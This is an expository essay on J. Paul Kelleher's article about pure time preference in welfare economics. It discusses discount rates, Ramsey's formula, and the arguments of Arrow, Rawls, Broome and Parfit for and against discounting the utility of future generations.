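# J. Paul Kelleher's "Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics"

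## What pure time preference is, and the case for a rate of zero

In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* (2017), J. Paul Kelleher, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asks whether economists who rank policies may give future people's utility (a number for how well their lives go) less weight than the utility of people alive now. He argues that they may not if the ranking measures only how good outcomes are, but that the lower weight may be justified if the ranking is meant to settle what ought to be done, as many economists intend. He closes with an argument, which he states but does not defend, that would rule out the lower weight even in the second case.

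Pure time preference means giving utility less weight the later it comes. The word "pure" distinguishes it from other reasons for caring less about later benefits, such as the expectation that later people will be richer.

*Economics & Philosophy* published the article in its November 2017 issue, along with two other pieces on discounting, both by philosophers. Christian Tarsney examines whether a discount rate measures the costs of climate change, and Hilary Greaves surveys the field in *Discounting for Public Policy*. Much of the interest in discounting comes from climate policy. People alive today, mostly in rich countries, would pay for cutting emissions, while the benefits would go largely to people in poorer countries and people not yet born.

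### How a V-function scores the future

Welfare economists compare states of affairs by the well-being of the people in them. They assign each person a utility, in units that allow comparison between people, and look for a function that combines all the utilities into one number. A state of affairs with a higher number ranks higher. A V-function assigns such a number to a whole path of consumption over time.

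The calculation starts with consumption, which covers what people buy and, in more careful versions, things without a market price such as clean air. A utility function, u, converts the consumption of an average person in year t into utility, u(c_t). Utility rises with consumption, but more and more slowly, because an extra hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The economist then multiplies the utility of year t by 1/(1+ρ)^t. Here ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which the weight on utility falls. Adding up the weighted utilities of all the years gives the score:

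V = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1+ρ) + u(c₂)/(1+ρ)² + …

If ρ is zero, every year counts the same. When the population changes, the economist also multiplies each year's term by the number of people alive. The usual version treats everyone alive in a given year as equally well off, a simplification that Greaves calls far from innocuous.

The value of ρ can change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose policy A yields 10 units of utility now and 10 in a century, and policy B yields 8 now and 13 in a century. With ρ at zero, B ranks higher, by 21 to 20. With ρ at 1%, people's utilities are the same, but utility a century away keeps only about 37% of its weight, so A ranks higher, by 13.7 to 12.8.

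### Discounting goods and discounting utility

Most policies are about money and goods, so economists usually want a discount rate for consumption. This rate, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which the weight on extra consumption falls. It follows from the V-function by a formula that carries the name of the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

δ = η·g + ρ

The letter g stands for the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Greaves writes δ for the rate that Kelleher calls ρ.

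The two terms on the right are independent, and only ρ discounts for the date itself. If η = 2, someone twice as rich gets a quarter as much from an extra dollar. With consumption growing by 2% a year, an extra dollar next year is then worth 1/1.02², or about 96%, of what it is worth now. This 4% fall comes entirely from people being richer, and it would be the same between two people alive today if one were 2% richer than the other.

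| ρ | δ, with η = 2 and g = 2% | Weight on utility a century away | Value today of an extra dollar a century away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 100% | about 1.9 cents |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | about 90% | about 1.7 cents |
| 1% | 5% | about 37% | about 0.7 cents |

As the top row shows, someone who rejects pure time preference altogether can still discount future consumption very heavily, provided that growth continues. If growth went into reverse, the growth term would turn negative, and an extra dollar for poorer descendants would count for more than a dollar today. The formula applies only to small changes to a path of consumption. Evaluating a policy large enough to alter the path itself requires comparing whole V-scores.

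The choice of rate has had large effects in practice. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, used a consumption discount rate of 1.4%, while the economist William Nordhaus used about 5%. Avoiding a dollar of damage a century from now is worth about 25 cents today at 1.4%, but less than one cent at 5%. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to this difference in rates.

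### Extinction, infinite futures and market rates

Stern set ρ at 0.1%, which Greaves points out represented the risk of human extinction rather than pure time preference. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, so the expected utility of a year that far away is about 90% of what it would be if survival were certain. A pure time preference of 0.1% would give the same discount, but on Stern's view the happiness of people in a hundred years matters as much as ours and is only slightly less likely to exist. A positive ρ therefore need not mean that anyone is discounting the future merely because it is later. To defend a ρ of 1% in the same way, one would have to believe that humanity has little better than a one-in-three chance of surviving the next hundred years.

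Kelleher sets aside this kind of uncertainty, along with uncertainty about growth. He asks about ρ in the strict sense, assuming the economist knows the outcome of each policy.

Kelleher also leaves out a technical problem about infinite futures. If people continued forever with one unit of utility a year, the undiscounted sum would be infinite, and the V-function could not rank that path against a better one. With ρ at 1%, the same path has a finite value of 101. Some theorists take this as a reason for a positive rate, but if it is one, it does not support any rate that economists actually use. Greaves thinks the strongest practical reply comes from the economist Partha Dasgupta, who points out that an arbitrarily small positive rate would avoid the problem. She gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year.

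Finally, Kelleher leaves the choice between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches to a separate paper. Here he takes the prescriptive question as given and examines the ethics of ρ. On the prescriptive approach, an economist builds the discount rate from ethical judgements about ρ and η and a forecast of g. On the descriptive approach, the economist infers the rate from market behaviour, such as the interest rates at which people lend and borrow. One defence of the descriptive approach is that market interest rates show how much present consumption the public will give up for later consumption, and that a democratic government should follow the public. Market rates apply to consumption, not utility, so a descriptive economist must subtract ηg to find ρ. An observed rate of 5%, with η = 2 and g = 2%, would leave 1% for ρ.

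### The case for zero

Most of those who argue for a rate of zero start from impartiality. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deserts are held fixed, it is hard to see how the value of the cure could depend on which year it is. She puts the word "argument" in quotation marks when she introduces this, which is fair, since the case consists largely of stating the principle and finding no objection to it. Still, distinguished economists and philosophers have long supported the principle.

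One of the earliest was the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In Book IV of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) asks whose happiness a utilitarian should count. He includes every being capable of pleasure and pain, as the view most in keeping with "the universality that is characteristic of their principle". He applies the same standard to time. He holds that, from a universal point of view, when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, and that a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about contemporaries. He allows one exception, that our effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain. Stern makes the same exception, which leaves ρ in the strict sense at zero.

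Ramsey reached the same conclusion in economics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he set out to calculate how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed the community would last forever, so the risk of extinction gave him no reason to discount, and he gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came merely from a weak imagination.

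Ramsey had earlier spoken differently about time, in an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* quote the talk, in which he described his picture of the world as drawn in perspective, with people large in the foreground and the stars tiny. "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time," he said, adding that the eventual death of everything had a present value of almost nothing. It is unclear whether he had changed his mind by 1928, but the two statements may not conflict. A person could see the world in perspective, from one particular place, and still think it wrong to plan a nation's saving that way rather than from the universal point of view, which is the view from no particular place.

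In Appendix F of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that distance in time should be treated like distance in space. Nobody proposes a spatial discount rate, on which a stranger's suffering would count for a little less with every mile. Parfit accepts that remoteness in time often goes along with things that do matter, such as less reliable predictions or richer beneficiaries. But these do not vary consistently with time, so economists who care about them should include them in the calculation directly. Parfit also imagines a choice, at equal cost today, between preventing a minor catastrophe in a hundred years and preventing a much greater one in two hundred. With ρ at 1%, the later catastrophe takes priority only if it is more than 2.7 times as bad. Over a gap of a thousand years, one death outweighs some 20,000 equally bad deaths at the later date.

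Kelleher addresses this tradition mostly through its recent members. He does not cite Sidgwick, and the only work of Parfit's he cites is *Against the Social Discount Rate*, a 1992 paper cowritten with the economist Tyler Cowen.

Recent critics of pure time preference include the political philosopher Simon Caney and the economists Christian Gollier and James Hammitt, who object that it discriminates by date of birth. Nobody chooses when to be born, and on this view a birth date is as irrelevant as skin colour to how much a person's well-being should count. The V-function weights utility by the year in which it occurs, not by the person's date of birth, so a pensioner and a child alive in 2080 get the same weight for that year. But when generations do not overlap, the later one lives entirely in more heavily discounted years, which has the effect that Caney and the others object to.

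Greaves adds an argument about the past. If the weight on utility falls steadily throughout history, then a death in the distant past was worse than an equally bad death today, which is absurd. Discounting only what lies in the future of the person judging avoids this, but makes the judgements change as time passes. She imagines Ben, for whom past and present utility count in full and future utility loses 60% of its weight with each day's delay. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two, as he could have foreseen on Monday. Greaves does not press this objection very hard, since Ben never tries to reverse a plan halfway through, and foreseeable regret is arguably a lesser fault than that.

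The most formal argument, which Greaves credits to Cowen, relies on the Pareto principle that one state of affairs is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose that Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that everyone else would fare the same either way. By the Pareto principle, it is better if she lives later. But if her life is worth 100 units now and 105 a century from now, a V-function with ρ at 1% values the later life at only about 39 and ranks the state in which she lives now as better. The argument assumes that the same person could live in either century. It also assumes that the V-function ranks states of affairs as better or worse, because the Pareto principle applies only to rankings of that kind.

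## Why economists discount, and what Kelleher says they are ranking

Economists who favour a positive ρ often grant that impartiality between generations is attractive, but they worry about how much people alive now would have to sacrifice if ρ were zero.

### The excessive-sacrifice argument

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) set out this worry in a lecture, *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*. He imagines a world in which all goods perish quickly, so nobody can save. Then the first generation, and no other, is able to make a single investment. For each unit of consumption they give up, every later period gets α extra units, forever.

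Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that an extra unit of consumption adds the same utility in every period. With ρ at zero, the gains add up without limit, so the investment pays however small α is. If α is 0.5%, the gains match the cost after 200 periods, and everything after that is profit. With a positive ρ, the gains have a finite value:

α/(1+ρ) + α/(1+ρ)² + α/(1+ρ)³ + … = α/ρ

If ρ is 1% and α is 0.5%, each unit given up yields benefits worth only half a unit, so the sacrifice is not worthwhile.

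In Arrow's own version, each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Even so, whatever share of its income the first generation invests, short of all of it, investing more would score higher. Arrow thinks nobody could accept this.

Arrow admits that an investment open to only one generation is artificial, so he also considers a world in which every generation can invest at the same return. If ρ is zero in that world, each generation should save a share 1/η of its income, a result Ramsey derived in 1928. The estimates Arrow cites put η at 1.5 or less, so each generation should save at least two-thirds of its income. Ramsey remarked that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concluded that ρ must be positive and "very tentatively" put it at about 1%. With η at 1.5 and growth between 1.2% and 2%, δ is then roughly 3% to 4%.

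A ρ of 1% still leaves saving high. In the same model, the share of income saved is (1 − ρ/α)/η. If the return on capital, α, is 5% a year and η is 1.5, raising ρ from zero to 1% lowers saving from 67% of income to 53%. Lowering it to 20% would require a ρ of 3.5%. Raising η to 5 while leaving ρ at zero would also lower saving to 20%, so someone who shares Arrow's intuition about saving need not raise ρ.

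Nordhaus used a similar example against Stern in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). He imagined a permanent loss that begins in two centuries and lowers average consumption from $130,000 to $129,870. By his calculation, Stern's assumptions would justify cutting average consumption today from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year to prevent it. If ρ were 1% instead of 0.1% and η stayed at Stern's value of 1, the largest justified cut would be under $140.

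This example is persuasive largely because it adds up a tiny loss over endless years, but one can build a similar case in which no time passes. One person could give up more than half of a year's income so that a vast number of contemporaries each avoid losing a tenth of one per cent of theirs. Anyone who finds that sacrifice excessive too is objecting to the adding up, and discounting for time would not remove the objection.

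Arrow took the excessive-sacrifice argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, along with a more technical one. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, call the technical argument the strong one because its conclusion is that treating endless generations equally leads to a logical inconsistency. Their reply to it depends on humanity eventually dying out, and they say little about the excessive-sacrifice argument. Hammond recalls that Arrow, over lunch, seemed ready to go along with a joint paper defending a discount for extinction risk alone. They never wrote it, so it is unclear whether Arrow was changing his mind.

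### Self-regard and parental concern

Arrow did not think the argument about saving refuted the case for impartiality, so he added a principle of self-regard, which holds that a person is an end and not merely a means to the welfare of others. He quoted the first-century rabbi Hillel, "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" He also drew on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people need not always comply fully with impartial morality. Applied to generations, this means that each may give its own utility more weight than that of later generations.

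This principle reduces the weight once, between the present generation and the next, and then keeps it constant. Arrow cites a survey in which people valued returns a hundred years away only slightly more than returns two hundred years away. With ρ at 1%, the nearer returns would count 2.7 times as much as the later ones.

The level weight also fails to prevent excessive sacrifice in his own example. If the utility of every later generation counts for a tenth as much as the first generation's, endless gains of 0.5% still add up without limit, and the first generation should still give up nearly everything. Self-regard alone is therefore not enough, and Arrow relies on a further argument, about a game between successive generations, to get to a steadily falling weight.

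Nordhaus compares a society's concern for later generations to that of parents, who care a great deal about their children and less about more remote descendants. This comparison fits a falling weight better. If a generation lasts thirty years, a ρ of 1% gives the next generation about 74% of the present one's weight, the one after that 55%, and the third 41%. Many people may feel roughly this way about their families, but it is a further claim that a government may weigh everyone's descendants this way when it sets policy.

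### The philosophers' reply

Many philosophers agree that the saving would be excessive but deny that this is a reason to discount. John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, accepts that utilitarianism may require early generations to save far too much, and that giving less weight to later welfare would make its results more acceptable. He takes this as a sign that the economist started from the wrong theory. He writes that pure time preference has "no intrinsic ethical appeal" and is used in "a purely ad hoc way" to moderate the results of utilitarianism. He takes the same view of adjusting the utility function, which would include raising η.

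Rawls limits saving in a different way, by asking what principles people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He thinks they would refuse to give any weight to position in time alone. People in the future could discount today just as we discount the future, and neither point of view has a better claim. They would instead ask how much they would be willing to save for their immediate descendants, and how much they would feel entitled to claim from their immediate predecessors. The duty to save lasts only until a society can maintain just institutions. After that, no generation has to save more merely to make later ones richer.

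Cowen and Parfit make a similar point in their 1992 paper. They argue that if one generation bears too much of the cost, the remedy is to add a principle of fair distribution between generations and leave the weight on later utility unchanged. Parfit gives the example of choosing whether to prevent a minor catastrophe or a much greater, later one, when both cost the same to prevent. Preventing the greater one requires no extra sacrifice from people alive today, so a concern about excessive sacrifice gives no reason to prevent the minor one instead, but a positive ρ can still favour doing so. Simon Caney, Dominic Roser and Darrel Moellendorf have since made similar arguments.

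### Goodness orderings and Dasgupta-Koopmans orderings

Kelleher replies that economists need not accept these critics' assumption that a V-function must rank paths by how good they are. He agrees with the critics if that assumption holds. But economists can choose which moral considerations a V-function's ranking is supposed to reflect, and Kelleher calls the range of those considerations its evaluative scope.

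One possible scope is a goodness ordering, which ranks paths only by how good they make the world, from no one's particular standpoint. It can take account of more than total utility. An economist who thinks inequality is bad in itself can rank unequal paths lower, and one who thinks a killing makes the world worse beyond the loss of life can subtract something for each killing.

A goodness ordering cannot include agent-relative reasons, which hold for a particular agent and need not hold for others. Kelleher explains this with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save several others. More people would survive, so the outcome might well be better, but the surgeon ought not to do it.

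A goodness ordering can't fully accommodate this by treating the killing as a very bad event. Suppose the surgeon could prevent five other surgeons from each killing someone, but only by killing one person. Five killings are worse than one, so a goodness ordering would favour the surgeon's killing. Most people would think that the surgeon still has a strong reason not to kill. That reason concerns what this surgeon does, so a ranking of outcomes from no one's standpoint leaves it out. Kelleher therefore draws the line at agent-relative reasons and not at some other departure from utilitarianism, such as a concern for equality.

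Kelleher uses the name "Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering," after the economists, for a ranking that also reflects agent-relative reasons. Such an ordering can place the outcome in which the surgeon kills below the one in which the surgeon does not, even if the first is better. He adds an asterisk to the name when the economist wants the ordering to settle what ought to be done. An ordering without the asterisk could include some agent-relative reasons and leave others for the decision-maker to weigh.

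Some arguments for a rate of zero look weaker when the scope is wider. The examples of the cured headache and of Sarah, who could live in either century, both concern whether a benefit's date affects how good it is. Someone can agree that it does not and still think that people alive now are permitted to favour their own interests, much as a father can spend more on his daughter's education than on a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's education matters less.

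Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* (his δ is Kelleher's ρ), accepts Kelleher's point and uses it against Caney's claim that a person's place in time cannot reduce their moral status. He replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that other people have a lower moral status or that everybody ought to value her more. This reply works against Caney's argument as stated, but a positive ρ would also need a relationship that weakens over time, which the reply does not yet supply.

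### Where economists stand

Ramsey used a goodness ordering, and as a utilitarian he also thought it settled what a nation ought to do. In his theory a positive ρ would misstate how good later enjoyments are, so his objection to discounting stands. The ethics chapter that Broome helped write for the 2014 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also ranks paths by goodness. It treats justice and rights as separate matters, so its ranking does not by itself settle which policy to choose.

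Kelleher thinks Koopmans, Dasgupta and Arrow, by contrast, rank paths by more than their goodness. The evidence is clearest for Arrow, who says outright that ethical obligation is agent-relative. He tests a discount rate by asking whether it implies more saving than one could credibly expect of people. A path could fail this test and still be the best one available, so Arrow cannot be ranking paths by goodness alone.

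Koopmans is harder to place. He said he preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations neutrally, but he wanted to see what a rate implied for saving before settling on it. This suggests he was looking for an acceptable policy and not only a measure of value. Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that he meant his arguments for discounting to apply to a whole society, and think he had in mind a single consumer planning over time. But his 1965 paper, which Kelleher cites, is about the best growth path for an entire economy. That is some evidence for Kelleher's reading.

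Kelleher also points to economists who let agent-relative reasons influence their choice of parameters. William Cline, who wrote *The Economics of Global Warming* (1992), supports a ρ of zero by appealing to the difference between harming people and failing to aid them. Doing little for distant strangers may be excusable, but emitting greenhouse gases harms later people, and Cline holds that those who cause a harm are in no position to give it less weight because it comes later.

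Dasgupta makes a related argument about η in *Discounting Climate Change* (2008). Mogensen reports that Dasgupta thinks the choice of η should take account of whether we would be responsible for inequality between generations. If causing an inequality is worse than finding one, that is a reason to use a higher η. Raising η from 2 to 3 changes the growth term in δ from 4% to 6% if consumption grows by 2% a year, but from −2% to −3% if it shrinks by 1% a year. A higher η therefore lowers the weight on later consumption if people get richer and raises it if they get poorer.

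Neither argument supports a positive ρ. Cline wants ρ to be zero, and Dasgupta's point is about a different parameter. Both do support the claim Kelleher needs at this stage, that some economists put more than goodness into a V-function. But if people alive now are causing the damage, reasons against doing harm seem more likely to count against discounting the victims than in favour of it.

### Whether this answers Rawls

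Rawls aimed his charge of ad hoc repair at people who start by maximizing utility over time and then discount because they dislike the result. Kelleher has a good answer for economists who did not start there. They may have kept the mathematical form of Ramsey's theory without its utilitarianism, and they have no mistaken theory to repair. If people have reason to give their own generation's interests extra weight, economists could represent that reason directly with a positive ρ.

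Rawls's second objection is that pure time preference is unjust, because the living "take advantage of their position in time to favor their own interests". This objection is about how generations ought to treat one another, so it has no obvious place in a goodness ordering, but it does belong in a ranking that settles what ought to be done. An economist who widens the scope to include Arrow's principle of self-regard therefore has to take Rawls's objection into account too, and it directly conflicts with Arrow's principle. Arrow thinks a generation may favour itself to some extent, while Rawls thinks a generation wrongs its descendants if it does so merely because it comes earlier.

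A wider scope also doesn't answer Cowen and Parfit. An economist can include a limit on sacrifice in a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering, but it would be more natural to include it as a limit than as a lower weight on later utility. A lower weight still gives the wrong result when two policies require the same sacrifice from people today. Kelleher has shown that economists need not be utilitarians, so a positive ρ need not be a mistake about value. This doesn't settle whether they have a good reason to use one.

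The rate would also be hard to set. Kelleher concedes that nobody has built the functions that would turn facts about rights into values of η and ρ. Arrow reached his 1% by judging how much saving was too much, without trying to measure how much self-regard is permissible. Reasons against harming are harder still to express as a yearly rate. Suppose two equally bad floods will happen in 2100, one because of today's emissions and the other from natural causes. People alive now would be harming the victims of the first flood and only failing to protect the victims of the second, but any given ρ discounts both floods equally.

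## The objections Kelleher weighs, and the argument left open

Kelleher grants without argument that pure time preference is wrong in a goodness ordering. Even some supporters of a zero rate find this hard to prove. In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, Broome (1992) suspends judgement on an argument much like the one about Sarah, who could live in either of two centuries. He points out that someone who values later wellbeing less can say it is better for her to live now. He favours a zero rate because he thinks utilitarianism creates a strong presumption of impartiality, and he has found no convincing argument against it.

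This leaves what Kelleher calls pure DK discounting, which is pure time preference within a Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering. According to Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Kelleher is attracted to the view that people may sometimes give priority to those nearer in time, but stops short of defending it. Kelleher does answer three objections, all from Broome.

### Neutral and relative discounting

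Two of the objections depend on a distinction between temporally neutral and temporally relative discounting. If discounting is neutral, everyone at every date uses the same weights, which fall steadily through history. If it is relative, people give the most weight to their own time and less to times further from it. The table shows both kinds with ρ at 1%, giving the judge's own year a weight of 1.

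| Kind of discounting | Year of the judgement | Weight on 1925 | Weight on 2025 | Weight on 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2025 | 2.70 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Neutral | 2125 | 7.32 | 2.70 | 1 |
| Relative | 2025 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Relative | 2125 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 |

In the neutral rows, 1925 counts 2.7 times as much as 2025 for both judges, so they never disagree about a ranking. In the relative rows they can disagree, because the judge in 2025 gives more weight to 2025 than to 2125, and the judge in 2125 does the opposite.

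Kelleher uses neutral discounting to answer one of Rawls's arguments, quoting Broome. Rawls thought that a principle of time preference would let people at different dates weigh one another's claims differently. Broome disagrees because every generation could accept the same steadily falling weights, with each generation counting for less than its predecessors and more than its successors. He thinks people who did not know which generation they belonged to might agree to act on such a principle, at least if history had no beginning and no end, because it would strain each generation's self-control less than impartiality does. But he does not find the principle plausible as a measure of how good outcomes are.

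### Thomas Hardy's fame

Neutral discounting gives the past more weight than the present, and Broome objects to this with the example of Thomas Hardy's posthumous fame. If fame after death is good for a writer, people today can still benefit Hardy by spreading his reputation, and neutral discounting would make this more important than an equal benefit to someone alive. The 1992 book uses Shakespeare instead. With ρ at 1%, a unit of wellbeing in 1928, when Hardy died, counts about 2.4 times as much as a unit in 2017. A unit in 1616, when Shakespeare died, counts about 54 times as much, and a unit for someone who lived in Athens 2,400 years ago counts over 20 billion times as much.

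Kelleher replies that these weights matter only if people can benefit the dead. If nothing people do now can change how well Hardy's life went, his wellbeing is the same under every policy, and multiplying it by 2.4 or by 20 billion cannot affect which policy ranks higher.

The reply works better for a ranking of what ought to be done than for a goodness ordering. Greaves objects that a goodness ordering with neutral discounting would rate a death in the distant past as worse than an equally bad death today, which is absurd even though nobody can do anything about the past death now. But Kelleher has already conceded that judgements of goodness should not discount for time, and a principle about what to do can ignore people whom no available act affects.

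Broome has another version of the objection that does not involve the dead. If the weight depends on when people were born, a younger person must value the wellbeing of older people, many of them still alive, above her own. This version does not apply to the usual V-function, which does not discount by date of birth.

Neutral weights also do not fit the reasons meant to justify pure DK discounting. Under Arrow's principle of self-regard, each generation may favour itself. Under neutral discounting, a generation may favour itself over its successors but must also favour its predecessors over itself, which no principle of self-regard would support. Relative discounting expresses the idea of self-regard more naturally, but it faces a different objection.

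### When the right choice becomes wrong

With relative discounting, a choice can be right when people make it and wrong later, even if nobody has learned anything new. Suppose policy X would give 10 units of utility to people in 2050, and policy Y would give 15 units to people in 2100. With ρ at 1%, people in 2025 value X at 7.8 and Y at 7.1, so they choose X. By 2100, the benefit of X is fifty years in the past, so people value X at 6.1 and Y at the full 15, and conclude that their ancestors chose wrongly. Broome thinks a moral theory should not produce such reversals.

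Kelleher answers with a claim by Arrow but does not assess it. In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming*, a 1999 chapter that largely overlaps with his 1995 lecture, Arrow argues that generations with relative values will end up acting as if they discounted neutrally.

The argument starts from Arrow's principle of self-regard, which gives all later generations the same weight. Each generation decides only how much to consume and how much capital to leave, and the next generation then makes its own decision. How much good a bequest does depends on what the heirs will do with it, which in turn depends on what they expect of their own heirs. Arrow treats this as a game between successive generations. He does not derive the solution himself but credits it to a 1968 paper by the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. He reports that the resulting path is "more or less" the one that some constant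 discount rate would produce, at least if utility is a power function of consumption.

An example with invented figures shows where the constant rate comes from. Suppose each generation gives every later generation half the weight it gives itself, η is 2, and capital earns 5% a year over generations of 25 years. In the steady solution of the game, each generation consumes about 53% of its wealth and leaves 47%.

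Now suppose the present generation leaves one more unit. The heirs consume 53% of it, and the present generation gives their enjoyment half weight. They pass on the other 47%. Because the heirs also give their successors half weight, they save only up to the point where a unit passed on does twice as much good as a unit consumed. The present generation gives the heirs and their successors the same half weight, so to it the units passed on are worth twice as much as the units the heirs consume. That cancels the half weight. Altogether the extra unit counts for

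0.53 × ½ + 0.47 × 1 ≈ 0.73

of what it would count for if the present generation gave the heirs' consumption full weight. A society that discounted utility by 27% every 25 years, which is a ρ of about 1.25% a year, would save exactly as much. The calculation is the same for every generation, so the rate stays constant although nobody's values contain it.

This result is elegant and close to Arrow's own estimate of 1%. Arrow says it provides a foundation for positive pure time preference, but as a moral foundation it has several weaknesses.

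The constant rate describes what the generations do, not what they value. In the example, people in 2100 can still think that people in 2025 should have chosen Y. Broome's objection was about such judgements, which the game does not bring into agreement even though it makes conduct predictable from one generation to the next.

The rate also depends on facts unrelated to how much self-regard is permissible. If capital earned 3% a year instead of 5%, the same half weight would produce a ρ of about 0.8%. An economist who uses a constant ρ to represent the ethics of self-regard would have to change it whenever the return on capital changed.

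More seriously, no generation would choose the game's outcome for all generations. In the example, every generation would prefer, by its own weights, that all of them leave 50% of their wealth instead of 47%, but each leaves less because it cannot bind its successors. A government that set ρ at 1.25% to match the game would be copying a failure of coordination, and it is hard to see why a ranking of what ought to be done should do that.

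Finally, the game does not apply to Arrow's example of an investment open only to the first generation, because later generations have nothing to decide. It therefore yields no constant rate to make up for what the level weight cannot do.

A level weight does have one advantage over a constant ρ, which makes the weight on distant people fall towards zero. Broome, following Parfit, thinks that even the remotest stranger must count for something, so the weight should have a lower limit. Lloyd, who defends giving priority to people nearer in time, also thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight levels off above zero, and he responds to the charge that this is inconsistent over time without relying on a game. The values of each of Arrow's generations respect such a limit, but the constant rate that describes their conduct does not.

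### The volcano

Broome's remaining objection is that pure discounting is ad hoc. If the worry is that people today will have to make large sacrifices for much richer people later, a higher η already addresses it, so ρ is not needed. Rawls also objected to ad hoc repairs, but his objection covered adjustments to the utility function as well.

Kelleher replies with a case in which later people would be poorer. Unless people prevent it, a volcano will erupt in the distant future and greatly reduce the consumption of everyone who lives after it. Under Business As Usual, people do nothing. Under Prevention, they stop the eruption at great sacrifice to themselves.

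An invented example shows how η affects the comparison. Consumption today is 100. Under Business As Usual, it stays there for seven generations, counting the present one, and then falls to 52 for everyone after the eruption. Under Prevention, it is 60 for every generation. Prevention therefore gives each of the first seven generations 40 units less and each later generation 8 units more. The middle column of the table shows how many generations must follow the eruption date for Prevention to score higher when ρ is zero. The last column shows how high ρ must be for Business As Usual to score higher if generations of 25 years follow forever.

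| η | Later generations needed for Prevention to win, with ρ = 0 | ρ above which Business As Usual wins, in an endless future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 25 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 19 | 0.19% |

Raising η strengthens the case for Prevention, which asks the first seven generations to sacrifice for later ones. At an η of zero, a unit is worth the same to everyone, so it takes 36 later generations, each gaining 8 units, to outweigh the 280 units the first seven lose. At an η of 2, people left with 52 units gain much more from each extra unit than people with 100 lose, so 19 generations are enough. A positive ρ weakens the case. At 1% a year, Business As Usual wins comfortably at all three values of η, even if humanity lasts forever, and η would have to be about 13 for Prevention to win.

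Kelleher is right that η cannot always replace ρ. An economist who thinks Prevention demands too much has a principled reason to want something other than a higher η, but this doesn't show that ρ is the right alternative. Arrow's form of self-regard would give little protection against those demands. If η is 1 and every later generation gets half weight, Prevention wins after 29 generations instead of 25. At a tenth of the weight, it wins after 58.

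A limit on sacrifice, set outside the V-function, would do better. Suppose ρ is zero, but no policy may take more than a quarter of any generation's consumption. Prevention takes 40%, so the limit rules it out no matter how many generations follow. In this case the limit and a ρ of 1% lead to the same choice.

A limit on sacrifice and a positive ρ lead to different conclusions when the sacrifice is small. Suppose the eruption is 600 years away and preventing it would lower everyone's consumption only from 100 to 98. With ρ at 1%, Business As Usual still ranks above Prevention at all three values of η, so everyone after the eruption loses nearly half of their consumption to spare earlier people a 2% loss. That 2% is clearly not an excessive sacrifice, so the limit would permit Prevention. With ρ at zero, Prevention would rank higher.

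Broome, also following Parfit, proposes a different kind of limit. He would set a minimum level of wellbeing and have the V-function assign a large negative value to anything below it, for any generation. This keeps the function impartial, but it does not limit sacrifice in the way Kelleher wants in the volcano case. If the minimum corresponds to a consumption of 55, the people who pay for Prevention stay above it at 60 and the victims of the eruption fall below it at 52, so Prevention looks even better. Broome's minimum protects people from being badly off, but the worry about excessive sacrifice is also about how much people have to give up, even if they end up better off than those they are helping.

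A limit on sacrifice also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the number, and a quarter of income is no less arbitrary than a ρ of 1%. A sharp limit would also forbid a policy that takes 26% of one generation's income to prevent a catastrophe for all the others, unless it made an exception for such cases. And an economist who wants a single function to settle what ought to be done would have to build the limit into it. Still, the objection to Prevention was about the size of the sacrifice, which the limit restricts, whereas ρ discounts benefits according to when they occur.

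### The closing argument

Kelleher's replies show at most that pure Dasgupta-Koopmans (DK) discounting survives these three objections, not that a positive ρ is correct. He ends the article with an argument that would make the replies irrelevant, because if it succeeds, economists would have to stop constructing DK orderings altogether.

Kelleher takes the argument's main idea from the 2014 IPCC chapter that Broome helped write. The chapter treats the methods of economics as suited to measuring how good outcomes are, and leaves justice and rights to other kinds of moral thinking. Applied to ρ, the argument is that economists should use V-functions only for goodness orderings, because their methods are suited only to those, and that pure time preference is wrong in a goodness ordering. It concludes that economists should always set ρ at zero.

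The argument depends mainly on the claim that economic methods are suited only to goodness orderings, because Kelleher has already granted that ρ should be zero in such an ordering, and few economists would insist on using a method for something it cannot do. Kelleher says that the argument, if sound, would be "a decisive objection" to the way much of welfare economics now uses pure time preference, but he does not say whether it is sound.

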